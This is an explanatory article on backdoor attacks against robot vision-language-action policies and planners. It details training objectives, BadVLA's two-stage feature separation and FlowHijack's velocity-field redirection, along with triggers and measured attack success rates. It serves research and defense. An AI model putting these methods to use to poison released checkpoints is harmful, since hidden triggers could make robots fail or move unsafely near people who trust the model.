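# Backdoors planted in the parameters of robot foundation models through malicious fine-tuning and released checkpoints

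## What is a backdoor in a robot's foundation model?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model's parameters and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Backdoors are a problem for robots because many robots now run on foundation models, which are large networks that one group trains on broad data and others download, adapt and share.

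Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, built a backdoored model and ran it on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm with seven joints. In one trial, the instruction was to knock down the leftmost plastic water bottle on a table. The arm succeeded when the scene held only the usual objects and failed when it also included a blue mug, the trigger. On tasks of this type, the model succeeded 44% of the time without a trigger and 8% of the time with one. An unmodified model scored 46% and 45%, so the extra object had little effect without the backdoor. Because the backdoored model failed more than half of its attempts even without a trigger, an owner could easily mistake a triggered failure for an ordinary one.

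### Policies and planners

The Franka arm ran a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. A backdoor in a VLA policy changes the robot's movements themselves.

A planner, one level higher, is a language or vision-language model that chooses the robot's next step and leaves other software to carry it out. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, describe the usual arrangement. The planner receives a command such as "clean the kitchen" and information about the scene, then breaks the command into steps. A translation module turns each step into a function call, a script or a basic motor command, and the hardware executes it. Sensors then report the outcome to the planner, which can revise the plan. A backdoor in a planner corrupts the choice of step, and the other software and the hardware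 may then carry out the bad step correctly. *StepTrigger* (2026), which attacks planners for legged robots, lists unsafe waypoints (intermediate positions on a route) and collisions among the possible results.

Some current systems use a single model both to plan and to control movement. The model in *π∗0.6* (2025), for example, predicts a subtask in text and, at a higher rate, generates the movements for it.

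### Inside a VLA policy

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open policy with 7 billion parameters that has since become a standard target for attack research. A vision encoder turns the camera image into numerical descriptions, one for each small patch of the image. A projector, a small network of a few layers, converts those descriptions into the format a language model uses for words. The language-model backbone, Llama 2, processes the converted patches along with the instruction. An action head then turns the backbone's result into robot commands. OpenVLA uses the language model's own output layer for this instead of a separate network.

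One OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. The model outputs each number as a token, the unit in which a language model produces text. OpenVLA divides the normal range of each number into 256 bins and assigns one token to each bin. To make room for these tokens, the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model then produces a movement token by token, much as it would produce a sentence. This method reuses existing language-model software almost unchanged, but it rounds every number to a bin and is slow, producing about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

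The other common output is an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts at once. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters and added an "action expert", a separate set of 300 million parameters, which produces chunks of 50 actions for control at up to 50 actions a second. The expert works by flow matching, which means that it generates a chunk by moving random noise along a learned velocity field. Training starts from a real chunk $A$ in a human demonstration and a sample of noise $\varepsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two:

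$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the real chunk. In between it moves in a straight line, with the constant velocity $A - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the observation $o$ (camera images, instruction and joint positions), and training reduces the squared error between its output and that velocity:

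$$\left\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau) - (A - \varepsilon) \right\|^2$$

When the robot is running, the policy has no demonstration to copy, so it starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly computes a velocity and moves the noise a short way in that direction. π0 takes ten steps of 0.1 each. Suppose the action is a single number, the noise is −1 and the network gives a velocity of 1.5 at every step. Each step then adds 0.15, and after ten steps the action is 0.5.

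An, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlowHijack* that backdoor methods designed for action tokens do not transfer directly to flow matching, because there is no token to replace. An attacker has to redirect the velocity field instead.

Developers have since combined and varied these designs. OpenVLA-OFT, the variant on the Franka arm with the blue mug, replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers, as *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains. The model in *π∗0.6* learns to predict action tokens alongside flow-matched chunks. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts the flow from the robot's most recent actions instead of noise. The overall design has changed less than the details. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes recent policies as a vision-language backbone, usually of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with an action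 head on top.

### From the developer to the robot

Pretraining gives a model broad abilities by training it on a large, varied dataset. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, usually for one robot and a few tasks. A checkpoint is a saved set of model parameters that others can download, then run or train further. A base checkpoint is one that its publisher intends others to fine-tune before use.

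OpenVLA shows how many groups can contribute to one model. Its developers started with Prismatic, an existing vision-language model that contains two vision encoders and a language model whose makers had released the weights but not the training data. The OpenVLA team trained this combination on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, using 64 data-centre GPUs for 14 days, and put the resulting checkpoints on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models.

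A user with a Franka arm can download a released checkpoint, record between 10 and 150 demonstrations of a task and fine-tune the model on them. This fine-tuning is clean if the demonstrations contain no trigger. Updating every parameter took the OpenVLA team 5 to 15 hours per task on eight GPUs.

Many users will prefer a LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique for language models. Each original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices $U$ and $V$, whose product is added to give $W + UV$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 32 reduces the number of trained values from about 16.8 million to about 262,000. In *OpenVLA*'s tests on a Franka arm, LoRA trained 1.4% of the parameters and reached a success rate of 68.2%, against 69.7% for full fine-tuning.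 It took 10 to 15 hours on a single GPU.

Pretraining the base model took 21,500 GPU-hours, more than a thousand times as many as fine-tuning it. Few users could repeat the pretraining, so they take the base checkpoint on trust. Someone who fine-tunes with LoRA trains only a percent or two of the parameters the robot runs.

### Where an attacker may stand

The published attacks put the attacker at one of three points on this route.

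*BadVLA* (2025) considers a customer who lacks the necessary hardware and pays an outside company to train a policy. An attacker inside that company can add training examples, change the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and interfere with the optimisation, but cannot alter the model's architecture or influence the robot after delivery. The customer may run the delivered model without changing it.

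An and colleagues instead consider an attacker who publishes fine-tuned checkpoints. The attacker downloads an open model such as π0, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and releases the result as a high-performance variant. The attacker has no contract with any victim and relies partly on the model's good performance on ordinary tasks to attract developers. A single upload may end up on many robots.

An attacker who publishes a base checkpoint potentially has the widest reach but also the hardest task, because the backdoor must survive fine-tuning that someone else designs and runs. Zhou and colleagues assume that this attacker controls the pretrained model until its release, and afterward cannot see the users' data or influence their fine-tuning. The Franka arm results belong to this setting because the arm's model underwent clean fine-tuning after the backdoor was inserted.

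In each case the attacker has white-box training access, meaning they can read and change the parameters, loss function and training procedure of the model that users will receive. An attack might not need that much control. A data-only attack, in which the attacker can only add training examples, would require much less access.

Backdoors predate robot foundation models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered backdoors introduced through both outsourced training and downloaded models. They trained a street-sign classifier to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was on them, while reducing its accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the image.

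### Patches, jailbreaks and malicious files

Other attacks can make a robot fail in ways that, to an observer, look much like the effects of a backdoor. The attacks differ in what the attacker has to change, and so in where a defender should look.

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes to cause errors in a model that no one has tampered with. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker must find a weakness that the model already has, and the resulting patch tends to be conspicuous. A backdoor's trigger can be an everyday object, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it.

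*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested patches and backdoors in the same simulated tasks. One patch method caused failure in 100% of trials on OpenVLA but only 39% on SpatialVLA, another open policy. The *BadVLA* backdoor, triggered by a red mug, caused failure in about 98% on both. These rates include trials that the policy would have failed without an attack, which probably account for some of the 39%, and Li and colleagues warn that this makes the rates hard to interpret. The contrast still fits how the attacks work, since a patch relies on quirks already in the model, while a backdoor relies on a weakness that the attacker trained into it.

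The same work gives examples of two kinds of backdoor. An untargeted backdoor only makes the robot fail its task. In the example, a basketball in the scene makes the arm do something irrelevant. A targeted backdoor makes the robot do something the attacker chose, such as picking up a bomb when the instruction contains the word "magic" and a purple ball is on the table.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. The attacker supplies it while the system is in use and does not change the model's parameters. On a robot, a jailbreak must also get the model to produce commands that the machine can execute. Huang and colleagues report that jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots because the plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. A backdoor compromises the model before anyone uses it, so the person giving the instruction may be innocent.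 *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists jailbreaks as attacks on planning alone and backdoors as attacks on perception, planning and action.

A backdoor consists only of numbers in the model's weights, so defenses against the more familiar threat of malicious code in a model file don't help against it. Some checkpoint formats can carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the file, which is a conventional attack on the user's computer. Scanners can search for such code, and file formats that hold only numbers exclude it, but a backdoor gets past both measures. Gu and colleagues picture a backdoor as a second network that detects the trigger and then overrides the first network. An attacker who cannot add a second network has to build its function into the weights of the first, which leaves the file with the same size and layout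 as a clean one.

### The test environments and what they measure

Most experiments on backdoored policies take place in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *LIBERO* to study how robots keep learning new tasks. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: where the objects are (LIBERO-Spatial), which objects they are (LIBERO-Object) or what the robot should achieve (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining 100 tasks mix these variations. Liu and colleagues split them into 90 short tasks for pretraining and ten long ones for testing, which attack papers usually call LIBERO-10. The split also suits backdoor research, because one group of tasks can stand in for a publisher's training and another for a user's. Zhou and colleagues planted their backdoor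 while training on the 90 short tasks, as a malicious publisher would, and then fine-tuned on clean data from the other suites, as a user would.

LIBERO remains the usual benchmark. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) again uses four LIBERO suites to test its attack on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its successor π0.5.

A second simulator, SimplerEnv, reproduces tasks for two real robots, the WidowX arm and Google's mobile robot. Researchers have used it mainly to test attacks on SpatialVLA. Physical trials are fewer and commonly use the Franka arm, partly because many robotics laboratories own one.

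Nearly all of this work uses two measures. The clean success rate is the share of tasks the robot completes when no trigger is present. The triggered success rate is the share of those same tasks it completes when the trigger is present. A working backdoor keeps the clean rate close to an unmodified model's and drives the triggered rate towards zero. Researchers also need to test the unmodified model under both conditions, because a strange object on the table may disrupt even a policy without a backdoor.

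| Test | Unmodified model: clean / triggered | Backdoored model: clean / triggered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, red mug | 96.7% / 93.3% | 96.7% / 0% | *BadVLA* |
| SimplerEnv, pick up a drink can | 80% / 70% | 70% / 0% | *BadVLA* |
| SimplerEnv, put a spoon on a towel | 16.7% / 16.5% | 14.6% / 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Franka arm, knock an object over | 46% / 45% | 44% / 8% | Zhou and colleagues |

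The LIBERO row is the clearest demonstration, because a policy that almost always succeeds starts to fail every time. The spoon task is much weaker evidence, since the unmodified policy already fails five times out of six. The rates for the drink can are all multiples of ten, which suggests few trials, so the ten-point gap in clean success may be noise. Many papers also combine the two rates into a single attack success rate (ASR), which measures how often the trigger has the attacker's intended effect, but their definitions vary.

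A low success rate when the trigger is present also doesn't measure how dangerous the robot's behavior is. LIBERO records a success when every condition on a list holds, such as the bowl being on the plate, so an arm that freezes harmlessly and an arm that sweeps everything off the table both count as failures.

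## How does a malicious training objective hide a trigger in a robot policy?

Fine-tuning adjusts a policy's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the policy's actions are from those in human demonstrations. An attacker with white-box training access can hide a trigger by changing this loss. The simplest change is to add a term that applies only to scenes containing the trigger.

### The joint objective

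The attacker needs two sets of examples. The clean set $D_c$ pairs each observation $x$ (camera images and an instruction) with the demonstrator's action $a$. The backdoor set $D_b$ pairs observations $x'$ that contain the trigger with actions $a^*$ that the attacker has chosen. Zhou and colleagues, who built the blue-mug backdoor for the Franka arm, trained on a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',a^*)\sim D_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),a^*)\big]$$

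Here $f_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the penalty for one wrong action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of examples. The average over $D_c$ is the clean loss and the average over $D_b$ is the backdoor loss. Both losses have a plus sign because the attacker wants both to be small, so that the policy copies the demonstrator in ordinary scenes and produces the attacker's action in triggered ones.

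The penalty depends on how the policy produces actions. OpenVLA produces action tokens, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the desired token. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. OpenVLA-OFT produces continuous numbers, and its penalty is the absolute difference between the predicted and desired actions.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor loss counts relative to the clean loss. At zero, the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who can only add data cannot set $\lambda$ directly, but can change the backdoor's weight through the number of poisoned examples. If poisoned demonstrations make up 4% of a dataset and all demonstrations are equally long, the backdoor loss counts about one twenty-fourth as much as the clean loss.

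Poisoned demonstrations can plant a backdoor even when they carry little weight in the training objective. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on mixtures of clean and poisoned demonstrations and counted how often the trigger made the robot carry out the attacker's whole action sequence. The average over four LIBERO suites was 61% when 2% of the demonstrations were poisoned, 75% at 4% and 76% at 10%.

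The joint objective hides the trigger because users test the policy in scenes without the trigger, where they can measure only the clean loss. A backdoored policy can therefore match a clean one on every test they run.

### Gradient interference

The same parameters have to reduce both losses, and the changes that reduce one may increase the other. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, call this gradient interference and consider it the main reason why older backdoor methods fail on VLA policies. A gradient lists how the loss would change with each parameter, and each training step moves the parameters a little way against it. Chen and colleagues compare the gradient of the clean loss, $g_c$, with the gradient of the backdoor loss, $g_b$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

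$$\cos(g_c, g_b) = \frac{g_c \cdot g_b}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues expect the gradients to oppose each other because a scene with a trigger looks almost the same as the scene without it, while the attacker needs the policy to produce a very different action.

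Suppose the last layer of a policy computes a one-number action $w z_1 + u z_2$ from two image features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. An ordinary scene has features (1, 0), and the same scene with the trigger has features (1, 0.2). The demonstrator's action for the ordinary scene is +1, and the attacker's action for the triggered scene is −1. If training uses squared error and both weights start at zero, the clean gradient points along (−1, 0) and the backdoor gradient along (1, 0.2). Their cosine is −0.98, so almost any step that improves one action worsens the other.

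A solution exists at $w = 1$ and $u = -10$, but it requires a very large weight on a faint feature, and training has to find it while the two losses pull $w$ in opposite directions. If the trigger changed the features more, the losses would conflict less and the solution would be easier to reach.

Chen and colleagues measured the cosine while fine-tuning OpenVLA with a LoRA adapter and a conventional combination of the two losses. The cosine settled at about −0.4, varying between −0.2 and −0.5, and the resulting policies were nearly useless. The table gives results for LIBERO-Spatial, where a benign policy completed 91.5% of tasks. Targeted success is the share of triggered trials in which the robot did what the attacker chose.

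| Attack in *ATAAT* | Attacker's access | Clean success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted BadNets | Data only | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Adapted *BadVLA* | Data only | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| *ATAAT*, added perturbation | Data only | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| *ATAAT*, dormant neurons | White-box | 78.1% | 72.5% |

The *BadVLA* in this table is adapted for attackers with less access and differs from the original two-stage method described below.

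*ATAAT* offers two ways to reduce the conflict. The data-only version adds a faint perturbation to each poisoned image alongside the visible trigger. The attacker computes this perturbation using a public image model, so that poisoned and clean examples produce gradients roughly at right angles. After training, the visible trigger activates the backdoor without the perturbation. The attack's success depends on how closely the public model resembles the victim's vision encoder. With two models trained to match images and text, targeted success stayed above 80%, but with two ordinary image classifiers it fell to 23% and 14%.

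The white-box version trains the backdoor only into neurons that are almost inactive on clean tasks, which account for about 1.8% of the tunable parameters. In Chen and colleagues' results, clean success was 13 points below the benign policy's, although they write that the method preserves the policy's existing abilities perfectly because every other parameter stays frozen. An altered neuron can still affect the output when a clean scene activates it.

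The measured conflict is believable, but it probably does not explain why the simpler attacks ruined the policy. For a small step of size $\eta$ against the joint gradient, the clean loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\|g_c\|\,\big(\|g_c\| + \lambda \cos(g_c,g_b)\,\|g_b\|\big)$$

With a cosine of −0.4, the clean loss still falls unless the weighted backdoor gradient is more than 2.5 times as long as the clean one. If the two are equally long, the policy still learns its ordinary tasks, at 60% of the normal rate. A negative cosine is also normal in successful joint training. Once training settles on a compromise, the two gradients cancel exactly, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero.

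Other results in *ATAAT* are also what one would expect if the clean gradient dominates. When Chen and colleagues left out the perturbation on LIBERO-10, targeted success dropped to 3.2%, but clean success was still 88.1%. The two attacks that used image classifiers also left clean success at 87% and 89%. In all of these runs, the backdoor failed but the policy kept its ordinary skill, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.5% in the table.

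Li and colleagues found that plain joint training often works. With 4% poisoned demonstrations and a visible object as the trigger, OpenVLA reached 98.9% targeted success and 98.2% clean success on LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Goal, the same method reached only 5.3% targeted success, with 94.8% clean success. Both success rates rose as they enlarged the LoRA adapter, which fits the idea that the two losses compete for limited capacity. Interference therefore seems a good explanation for why some backdoors are not learned, but a weaker one for why a whole policy would break down.

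### Stage I of BadVLA: separating the features

*BadVLA* avoids the conflict by training on the two losses in separate stages. Stage I trains only the perception module, which turns images into features, and Stage II trains only the backbone and action head, which turn features into movements. In the OpenVLA experiments, Stage I trains only the projector, the small network between the vision encoder and the language model. Everything the language model receives about the scene passes through this network.

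Before Stage I begins, the attacker makes a frozen copy of the original perception module to serve as a reference. For each image and instruction, the attacker then computes three sets of features:

- $h$, from the clean image and the module in training
- $h'$, from the same image with the trigger and the module in training
- $h^{\text{ref}}$, from the clean image and the frozen copy

With $d$ for the distance between two sets of features and $\alpha$ for a weight, Stage I minimises the average of

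$$d(h, h^{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\, d(h', h)$$

The reference term, $d(h, h^{\text{ref}})$, keeps the features of clean images close to what they were before the attack. The separation term, $d(h', h)$, has a minus sign, so reducing the total loss pushes the features of triggered images away from those of clean ones. Improving one term can worsen the other, because the same projector processes both kinds of image. Neither term involves an action, and the Stage I examples contain only images and instructions.

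Stage I pushed the features of clean and triggered images far apart. Before the attack, their cosine similarity was 0.98 (an angle of about 11 degrees), so the trigger made almost no difference to the policy. After Stage I, the similarity was 0.21 (about 78 degrees).

The two-feature example above also started with a similarity of 0.98. Lowering it to 0.21 while keeping the clean features at (1, 0) requires raising the trigger's feature from 0.2 to about 4.7. This also weakens the opposition between the gradients, from −0.98 to −0.21. An attacker could then teach a particular action with a weight of about −0.4 instead of −10, though *BadVLA* does not do this.

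### Stage II: why the robot fails without learning a malicious action

In Stage II, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and action head on clean demonstrations with the ordinary loss. This stage has no backdoor loss to conflict with it. Freezing the perception module protects the separation created in Stage I, which further training on clean data could weaken. The attacker can keep the module frozen only until the model is delivered, and whether the backdoor survives a user's own fine-tuning is disputed.

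After Stage II the policy performs its tasks well, but its later layers have learned to turn only the features of clean scenes into appropriate movements. When the trigger appears, the perception module produces features unlike any in the Stage II training data, and the later layers turn them into movements that have little to do with the task.

In the two-feature example, $z_2$ is always zero in clean scenes, so training on them brings $w$ to 1 and leaves $u$ unchanged. If $u$ is −0.3, the triggered scene would have given an action of 0.94 before Stage I, close enough to the correct value of 1 that nobody would notice. After Stage I, the same weight gives about −0.4, and the arm moves the wrong way. If $u$ were +0.3 instead, the action after Stage I would be about 2.4, which is in the right direction but more than twice as far as it should be. The attacker has amplified a part of the policy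 that clean training does not correct, but has not chosen the resulting action.

A real policy has thousands of features and repeats its prediction many times in a task, so the failures look more complicated. In the trajectories that *BadVLA* reports, the arm usually starts normally even with the trigger in view. It then strays from its path, the errors add up from step to step, and it misses the grasp. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked inside policies with this backdoor and found that the trigger makes the model's uncertainty nearly uniform across the image, which weakens the contrast between task-relevant objects and the background.

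The attack is untargeted for the same reason. The separation term rewards distance in any direction, and Stage II contains no triggered examples, so the training never specifies what the robot should do when the trigger appears, and the attacker can choose when the robot fails but not how. *BadVLA* leaves open whether a targeted version would work.

Untargeted failures can still be physically unsafe. Chen and colleagues scored failed attempts by adding penalties for overloaded joints, excessive speed and collisions. Failures of a benign policy averaged 15.2, while triggered failures of a *BadVLA* policy averaged 150.7. Their main experiments used an adapted version of the attack, so the *BadVLA* figure may not hold for the original.

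### Results in simulation

*BadVLA* reports an attack success rate that combines the effect of the trigger with the policy's performance on ordinary tasks. Let $C$ be the clean success rate and $T$ the triggered success rate, with the subscript $b$ for the backdoored policy and 0 for the unmodified one. The measure is

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left\{1,\ \left(1 - \frac{T_b}{T_0}\right)\frac{C_b}{C_0}\right\}$$

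On the four LIBERO suites the results with OpenVLA were:

| Suite | Clean success, unmodified | Clean success, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.3% | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 95.0% | 96.7% | 100% |

These ASR values are exactly what the formula gives if the backdoored policy completed no triggered tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, for example, 95.0 divided by 98.3 is 96.6%. The ASR is therefore below 100% because clean success fell slightly, and the trigger itself seems to have worked every time. Almost all the success rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 trials per suite. One trial would then move a rate by 1.7 points, so the average fall in clean success, from 96.7% to 95.9%, could easily be chance.

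Larger tests by other groups gave similar results. Fu and colleagues reran the attack with 500 episodes per suite. The policy succeeded in 94.0% to 98.6% of episodes without the trigger, depending on the suite, and in none with it. Li and colleagues tried the attack on three policies. With a digital image patch as the trigger, failure rates averaged 100% on OpenVLA, 99.5% on SpatialVLA and 98.8% on π0-fast, a variant of π0 that produces action tokens. With a real object, the red mug, π0-fast failed 98.7% of the time, about as often as the other two. The method is therefore not specific to OpenVLA. The evidence from SimplerEnv is weaker. The backdoored policy always failed under the trigger in the drink-can test, but that test probably involved few trials.

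*BadVLA* worked with several kinds of trigger, including a block of pixels, a mug and a red stick, and continued to work when the trigger changed size or position. Compressing the image or adding noise made little difference. This suggests that Stage I ties the backdoor to a fairly general representation of the object rather than to exact pixels. A similar object might therefore set off the backdoor by accident, which success rates on standard LIBERO scenes would not reveal.

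### What each part contributes

*BadVLA* removed parts of its method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Version | Clean success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 96.7% | – |
| Full attack | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| Without the reference term | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Without the separation term | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Without Stage II | 0% | 0% |

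A policy trained through both stages without the separation term still performed its tasks, but the trigger had almost no effect. This is the most direct evidence that the backdoor depends on that term. Clean training of the later layers does not create the weakness by itself.

Without the reference term, the ASR drops to 76.5% because the policy gets worse at ordinary tasks, while the trigger stays about as strong. In every suite, the ASR equals the backdoored policy's clean success rate divided by the unmodified policy's, so triggered success must still have been about zero. Clean success fell most on the long tasks of LIBERO-10, from 95.0% to 38.3%. Clean performance probably fell because nothing held the features of clean images in place during Stage I, and Stage II could not fully correct the drift. Long tasks would suffer most because small errors have more time to accumulate. The reference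 term therefore does little to strengthen the trigger and mainly keeps the policy good enough for a user to accept.

Without Stage II, the policy completes no tasks. The formula then gives an ASR of zero whatever the trigger does, so this row doesn't show whether the features had separated. It does show that the reference term alone cannot preserve a working policy. Even with that term, Stage I probably shifts the clean features too far for the later layers, which were trained on the old ones, and Stage II refits those layers. The attack therefore needs the clean demonstrations that restore the robot's skill, although someone inspecting them would find nothing suspicious.

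## How does an attacker choose what the triggered robot does?

An attacker who wants a specific behaviour, rather than the arbitrary failures *BadVLA* causes, must include that behaviour in the training objective. The policy must then carry it out over many consecutive predictions while the robot moves.

### Why failure is easier than a commanded motion

To move an object, a robot has to approach it, grasp it, lift it and release it, and the object has to stay where it lands. An attacker who wants the task to fail only has to spoil one of these five stages, while one who wants the robot to do a different task needs them all to work. If each stage worked 90% of the time, the robot would complete the attacker's task in only 59% of attempts.

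Huang and colleagues measured, in the same triggered trials, how often the robot failed its own task and how often it completed the attacker's. One attack they tested, GoBA, uses poisoned demonstrations to make the robot put the trigger object on a plate. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, the robot failed its own task in 94.2% of triggered trials but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. In 500 triggered trials on LIBERO-Spatial, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object, but in about half of them it lifted the object and never properly released it. The backdoor had changed the robot's goal without giving it the skill to complete the new task. This was a hard test for GoBA, because only 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned.

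Failure also has a higher baseline rate than targeted behavior. An unmodified OpenVLA failed 32.3% of trials with the trigger object present but never performed the attacker's task. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between causing failure and producing chosen actions on three policies. The untargeted *BadVLA* backdoor made nearly every trial fail on all three, while their own targeted attack, BackdoorVLA, produced the attacker's whole action sequence in 75% of trials on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast.

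On a physical arm, the gap between disrupting the instructed task and completing the attacker's task partly reflects the robot's general ability. Huang and colleagues put their own targeted backdoor into π0.5 and tested it on a six-joint arm. With the trigger present, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials and completed the attacker's task in 46 (57.5%). Without the trigger, the same model completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks, so it did about as well at the attacker's task as at its normal work. Many of the 72 failures would probably have happened without the trigger.

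### From action tokens to a velocity field

If a policy produces action tokens, an attacker can replace the demonstrator's token with another, and training then raises the new token's probability. A flow-matching policy has no action tokens. At every flow time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the ordinary flow-matching loss trains its network to produce the velocity $A - \varepsilon$, which carries the noise $\varepsilon$ to the demonstrated chunk $A$. An attacker who wants the chunk $A^*$ instead has to change the velocity for many combinations of noise and flow time.

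The simplest way to do this is to replace $A$ with $A^*$ in the triggered examples and keep the same loss. This is the joint objective again, with squared velocity error as the penalty. Feature separation can carry over too. An and colleagues adapted *BadVLA* to π0, using a block of white pixels as the trigger, and caused 95% to 100% of tasks to fail. Token substitution has no direct equivalent in flow matching, as they note, but flow-matching policies are still vulnerable to older kinds of backdoor.

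### FlowHijack: redirecting the early field

An and colleagues designed *FlowHijack*, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, specifically for flow matching. It redirects the velocity field only early in generation, up to a flow time $\tau_0$. With $o'$ for an observation that contains the trigger, the backdoor loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U[0,\tau_0]}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o', \tau) - (A^* - \varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

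where $A^{\tau}$ now mixes the noise with the malicious chunk $A^*$. The early part of generation sets the rough shape of a movement and the later part refines it. An and colleagues wanted to change the robot's aim while leaving the refinement intact, so that the malicious movement would still look smooth.

A second term matches the magnitude of the triggered velocity to that of the normal one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\Big|\, \| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o', \tau) \| - \| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau) \| \,\Big|$$

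Training treats the normal magnitude as a fixed number, so this term changes only the behaviour in triggered scenes. The full objective adds both new terms to the ordinary loss, which still has most of the weight.

The velocity in these formulas is the rate at which noise turns into an action chunk, not the speed of the arm. The magnitude term affects arm speed only indirectly, through the size of the actions, but it does seem to help. In one task that An and colleagues plotted, the hand's speed jumped erratically to more than 20 metres per second without the term and stayed close to the normal profile with it. Only the comparison is informative, because even the normal profile peaked at 6 to 7 metres per second, which is implausibly fast for a tabletop arm.

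*FlowHijack* offers the attacker two effects. In pose locking, $A^*$ is the same constant chunk in every scene and is meant to hold the robot in a fixed position. This works when the actions are target positions, because the arm moves to one pose and stays there. When the actions are displacements, as in OpenVLA, a chunk of zeros stops the arm, but any other constant would keep it moving.

The other effect adds a small persistent offset to the robot's normal action, $A^* = A + \delta$. The arm still heads for the right object but misses the grasp. An observer could easily mistake this for poor calibration.

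### Triggers based on the state of an object

*FlowHijack* can use the state of an ordinary object as its trigger, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. Nobody has to bring a strange object into the room, and a user could set off the backdoor without knowing it. An and colleagues also tried background details, including a potted plant and a person wearing a watch.

The table gives the ASR on π0 with an object-state trigger. ASR here means the share of triggered tasks that failed.

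| Suite | Adapted *BadVLA* | Pose locking | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 62.2% | 57.8% | 64.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 11.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Object | 68.9% | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 13.4% | 73.3% | 91.1% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored policy's task success rate stayed within about three percentage points of the unmodified policy's. Background triggers produced attack success rates of 89% to 100% on three suites and about 68% on LIBERO-Object.

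An and colleagues attribute the poor results of *BadVLA* on two suites to the similarity of the scenes. An upside-down cup looks much like an upright one, and a good vision-language backbone has learned to give them similar features, so an attack that has to push those features apart works against the backbone's training. This makes sense, but it doesn't explain why the two methods performed about equally on LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-Object.

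The trigger was fairly specific. On LIBERO-Goal, the attack worked when the cup was upside down, wherever it stood and at any size from half to twice the original. When the cup was upright or on its side, about 10% of tasks failed, compared with 2% to 6% for the backdoored policies without a trigger. The backdoor may occasionally activate by mistake, or the additional cup may get in the way.

The attack success rate (ASR) counts any failure, so it doesn't measure whether the robot did what the attacker chose. The best evidence for that comes from a filter that discarded runs in which the hand ended more than 10 cm from the task's goal. On LIBERO-Goal, the filter cut the ASR of pose locking from 100% to 17.8%, but cut the offset attack's ASR only to 82.2%. Pose-locked arms usually ended far from the goal and offset arms close to it, which is what each attack was designed to do.

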